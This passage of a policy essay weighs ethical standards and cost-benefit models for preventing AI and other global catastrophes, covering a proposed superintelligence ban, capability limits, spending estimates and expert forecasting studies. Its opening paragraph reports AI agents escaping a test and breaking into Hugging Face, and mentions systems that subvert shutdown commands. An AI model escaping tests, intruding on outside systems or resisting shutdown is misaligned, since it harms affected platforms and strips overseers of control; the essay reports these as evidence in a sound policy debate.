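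Standards that value human control for its own sake give the most direct support to Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. His announcement refers to machines that humans cannot control, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes his office as including systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Someone who thinks people should govern themselves even if a machine would govern better has a reason to reject superintelligence at any level of safety. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement also cited a July attack in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack is evidence that control can fail, but whether control matters more than curing diseases is a question of values.

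The case for the ban also depends on safety research making progress without the systems the ban forbids. Bostrom expects the most useful research to begin once AGI exists, and the ban would prevent that stage from starting. If he is right, a country that lifted its ban after 30 years might find that the risk had fallen less than it had hoped. If research on weaker systems works nearly as well, the ban would slow safety progress much less.

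Other countries would also have to stop. The bill directs the United States to seek international agreements, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some reason to think they are possible. It models two rival states that care only about their own interests, and finds that pausing becomes each state's best choice once the risk of catastrophe is high enough compared with what that state could gain from racing. The threshold depends partly on how far apart the two states' capabilities are. Bostrom worries that without tight enforcement a ban would leave the work to the least cooperative states, and that strict global enforcement might become oppressive or make the ban impossible to lift. These claims are mostly predictions, and people with the same standard could disagree about them.

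The temporary pause requires weaker assumptions than the ban. Anyone who thinks that safety rules would raise the chance of success by at least 2.5 percent for each year they take to write can support the pause, even without giving any weight to future people.

### Limits that move with the evidence

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This puts control ahead of every other benefit, as a supporter of the ban might. They disagree with such a supporter about the facts, because they think companies may be able to demonstrate control one step at a time.

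The proposal also assumes people can measure capability. OpenAI suggested using a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. And the proposal assumes danger grows gradually enough for a warning to appear before a company crosses a dangerous limit.

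The productivity of safety research may matter most of all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a related rule that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe rather than capability, and lets AI development fall at most 12 months behind schedule so that a rival can't overtake. Its main scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the final model without protection would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline.

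If safety research is productive enough, people with very different standards can agree on much. One plan puts all of a company's computing power into safety research first, then develops AI at the usual pace. Even if research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the service's value over five years. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, so readers can apply their own standard. But almost anyone would accept a year's delay to raise the chance of survival from 25 to 92 percent, so the value of N hardly matters.

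The choice of standard matters when a company has to decide whether an 8 percent risk of failure is safe enough. If future people count for nothing, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success from 92 percent to about 94.3 percent. If N is 999, a rise to 92.0023 percent is enough. One person could therefore take "adequate" in Altman and Brockman's proposal to mean a risk of 19 percent, while another could take it to mean less than 1 percent.

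Safety tests may not be able to distinguish those levels of risk. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, and finds that they identify "clearly terrible" systems but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Such tests could be useful to a company that accepts a 19 percent risk, but a company that wants the risk below 1 percent would need much better tests before it could raise the limit.

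## Spending to prevent catastrophes: where standards agree and where they part

A government that has barely started preventing catastrophes may not need to choose a normative standard yet, because the first projects could be worth their cost under almost any standard. But a company that has already cut its risk to 8 percent needs a standard to decide whether to reduce it further.

Suppose the United States could lower the risk that everyone dies in the next ten years by 0.1 percentage points, and it counts only the 330 million Americans now alive. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is

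0.001 × 330 million × $10 million = $3.3 trillion.

That is $10,000 per American, or about 12 percent of what the country produces in a year. If all future people together matter as much as the living, the figure doubles to $6.6 trillion, and if they matter nine times as much, it reaches $33 trillion.

### A plan that costs $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley make this argument with more cautious numbers in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often defend such spending by pointing to the vast number of people who might live later. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't rely on that reasoning, because most voters have only limited concern for whether future generations exist and because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

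They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for pandemics and 10 percent for AI. Together, these give a 17 percent risk per century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

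Their plan includes prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear safeguards and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious assumptions reduce the $3.3 trillion step by step.

| Assumption added | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut |
|---|---|
| Everyone would die, and each life is worth $10 million | $3.3 trillion |
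| Only five in nine people would die | $1.8 trillion |
| Each life is worth $7 million, the low end of an official range | $1.3 trillion |
| The whole benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year | $0.65 trillion |

The plan still passes even if only people alive in 2025 count, because they would receive about 80 percent of the American life-years it saves. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, and a cut of that size would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

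### When to stop

The standards disagree about how much more to spend once the government has funded the best projects. Suppose the first $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and each further $400 billion cuts it by half as much as the one before. Someone who values the first cut at $3.3 trillion, and later cuts in proportion, should stop after four rounds, because the fifth would be worth only about $206 billion.

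| Weight of all future people relative to the living | Rounds worth paying for | Total cost | Share of the removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $1.6 trillion | 94% |
| 1 | 5 | $2.0 trillion | 97% |
| 9 | 7 | $2.8 trillion | 99% |
| 999 | 14 | $5.6 trillion | 99.99% |

Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. One reason is that each measure reduces the risk by less when others are already in place. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the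 second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

The gap between the two policies depends on how fast returns fall. If the second round removed half as much risk as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, someone who counts only living Americans would stop after 8 rounds, having removed 0.27 points. Someone who gives future people a weight of 999 would want 8,250 rounds, which would remove 0.96 points and cost $3,300 trillion, about 40 times what the world produced in 2017. Shulman and Thornley give good reasons to expect steep declines, but they don't measure how steep the declines are.

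The standards also favor different projects. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization would save hardly anyone alive today, but they might preserve humanity's future. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times as likely as one that causes an existential catastrophe, so nuclear war matters relatively less to someone concerned mainly with later generations.

Shulman and Thornley would set spending on refuges according to what the public is willing to pay for the sake of the far future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. They ask longtermists to commit to that limit in politics, partly so that other citizens needn't fear what longtermists would do with power. Someone who thinks future people have equal claims could object that future people have the most at stake but no say in the amount.

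### A budget for AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP, a country's yearly output, should go to reducing the danger from AI. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His rule for the best budget is

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

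Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of average consumption, the calculation gives prevention spending of about 1.8 percent of GDP.

In his full model, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If a country spends a share s of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk, in percent, is

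0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10s).

Jones calculates that the best share to spend is 15.8 percent, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Giving weight to a future population as large as today's raises the share to 29.5 percent and lowers the remaining risk to 0.56 percent. He also ran the model 10 million times with varied assumptions. When he counted only living people, the average best share was 8.1 percent, and spending nothing was best in a third of the runs, compared with 15 percent of runs when he included the future population.

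These budgets are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending cuts the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000. This mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one year's cost. With all ten years counted and his other assumptions unchanged, the best share of GDP to spend is zero if only living people matter and about 5 percent if the future population matters too.

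That doesn't make AI safety a bad investment. Jones's assumptions imply that the first $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their plan. His formula also doesn't allow for a few cheap projects that work unusually well, which seem likely in a neglected field. Shulman and Thornley estimated that yearly spending on preventing an AI catastrophe was below $100 million when they wrote. The case for initial spending therefore depends on what the first projects can achieve, which neither paper has measured.

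### What a life is worth when everyone is at risk

Economists usually study risks of about 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a risk of that size is worth $1,000. At the same rate, people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk, which is more than most earn in a year, and $10 million to avoid certain death, which hardly anyone has. A cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points is ten times the size economists usually study, so valuing it at $10,000 per person may be somewhat too high. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million per life, which leaves some margin for this.

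Health economists often value years of healthy life instead. At $100,000 per healthy year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit of their plan at $412 billion, barely above its cost. American analysts often cite a limit of $50,000, which would halve the benefit and leave the plan as a whole costing more than it is worth on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley consider that limit outdated and think many parts of the plan would be worth funding even under it. Two people who both count only benefits to people alive today could still disagree about the other parts.

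A catastrophe on this scale could also destroy languages, cities and the work of earlier generations, which adding up deaths may leave out. Someone who values these has a reason to spend more on prevention, even if they don't care whether future people exist.

### Where the risk estimates come from

Under the assumptions that give a benefit of $0.65 trillion, the plan breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 by asking readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we knew in 2025. They think the plan would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgment of plausibility, and someone who thinks the danger itself is tiny has no reason to accept it.

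In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this use of probabilities for AI. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past events to count, as car insurers do, and no precise model for calculating the odds, as poker players do. Their estimates are therefore personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost by restricting AI either.

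Shulman and Thornley make a good case for spending to prevent pandemics because they can draw on a historical record, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of their plan costs.

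### Do people disagree about facts or values?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find out why estimates of AI risk differ so much. The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The concerned participants were experts referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

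The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Near-term predictions don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, and they expected the answer to one of the best to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

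The groups agreed on more than those figures suggest. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Their estimates of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

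These forecasts are more than three years old, and the study was not designed to detect differences in values. The institute chose participants whose probabilities differed and asked them about those probabilities. Two participants who agreed on a probability of 20 percent might still have wanted very different budgets.

Jones's model, counting all ten years of spending, gives a rough idea of how much each kind of disagreement could matter. The table treats each group's forecast as the chance that AI kills everyone after ten years, which exaggerates both forecasts.

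| Risk with no spending | Best yearly share of GDP, counting living people only | Adding a future population equal to today's | Adding one nine times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (skeptics) | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 1% (Jones) | 0% | 5% | 26% |
| 20% (concerned) | 23% | 36% | 55% |

The percentages depend on Jones's guess about how effectively spending reduces risk, so they aren't recommendations. Replacing the skeptics' forecast with the concerned group's adds 23 to 52 percentage points to the budget, while counting the larger future population adds 3 to 32. Over this range, the forecast matters more than the standard, but when the risk is 1 percent, whether to spend anything depends on the standard.

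Newer studies, including an analysis of podcast interviews by Koçak and colleagues, also suggest that the disagreement is mainly about facts. Two of the guests they compared, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, regard human extinction as unacceptable. But they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

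In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted. They tended to see future AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, and those who saw it as a tool wanted human-level AI sooner. He also asked them to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The average was 3.4 among those who wanted human-level AI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. This links a policy preference to a factual belief, but the preference may have come first, because people who want the technology have a motive to believe they can turn it off.

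Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Both are factual questions. The experts strongly favored targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. That difference could come from different values, different forecasts or both.

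Forecasts can also change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact. If experts' forecasts converge, differences in values will account for more of any remaining disagreement.

### A policy that rests on a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor show how much a factual prediction can shape policy. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, partly because owners had to redesign their factories. They also expect people to stay in control, because a robot that ignored traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly would fail long before anyone trusted it with something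 important.

They therefore favor resilience, the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong, over nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. If AI develops as they expect, confining it to a few companies would concentrate power and leave many products with the same weaknesses. But they acknowledge that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if superintelligence were coming. Someone who shares all their values but not their forecast could want to ban the open release of powerful models. They doubt that compromise would work, since a measure that reduces one danger can increase the other.

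Values still play some part. One view is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might accept weaker evidence for restricting freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless support measures they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be, including more research on its risks and better early-warning systems. They would also welcome more spending on preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley's plan includes much of this, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe or the importance of future people could still fund some of the same work. The two pairs would disagree about whether to treat bioterrorism as an AI risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would direct money to the wrong defenses.
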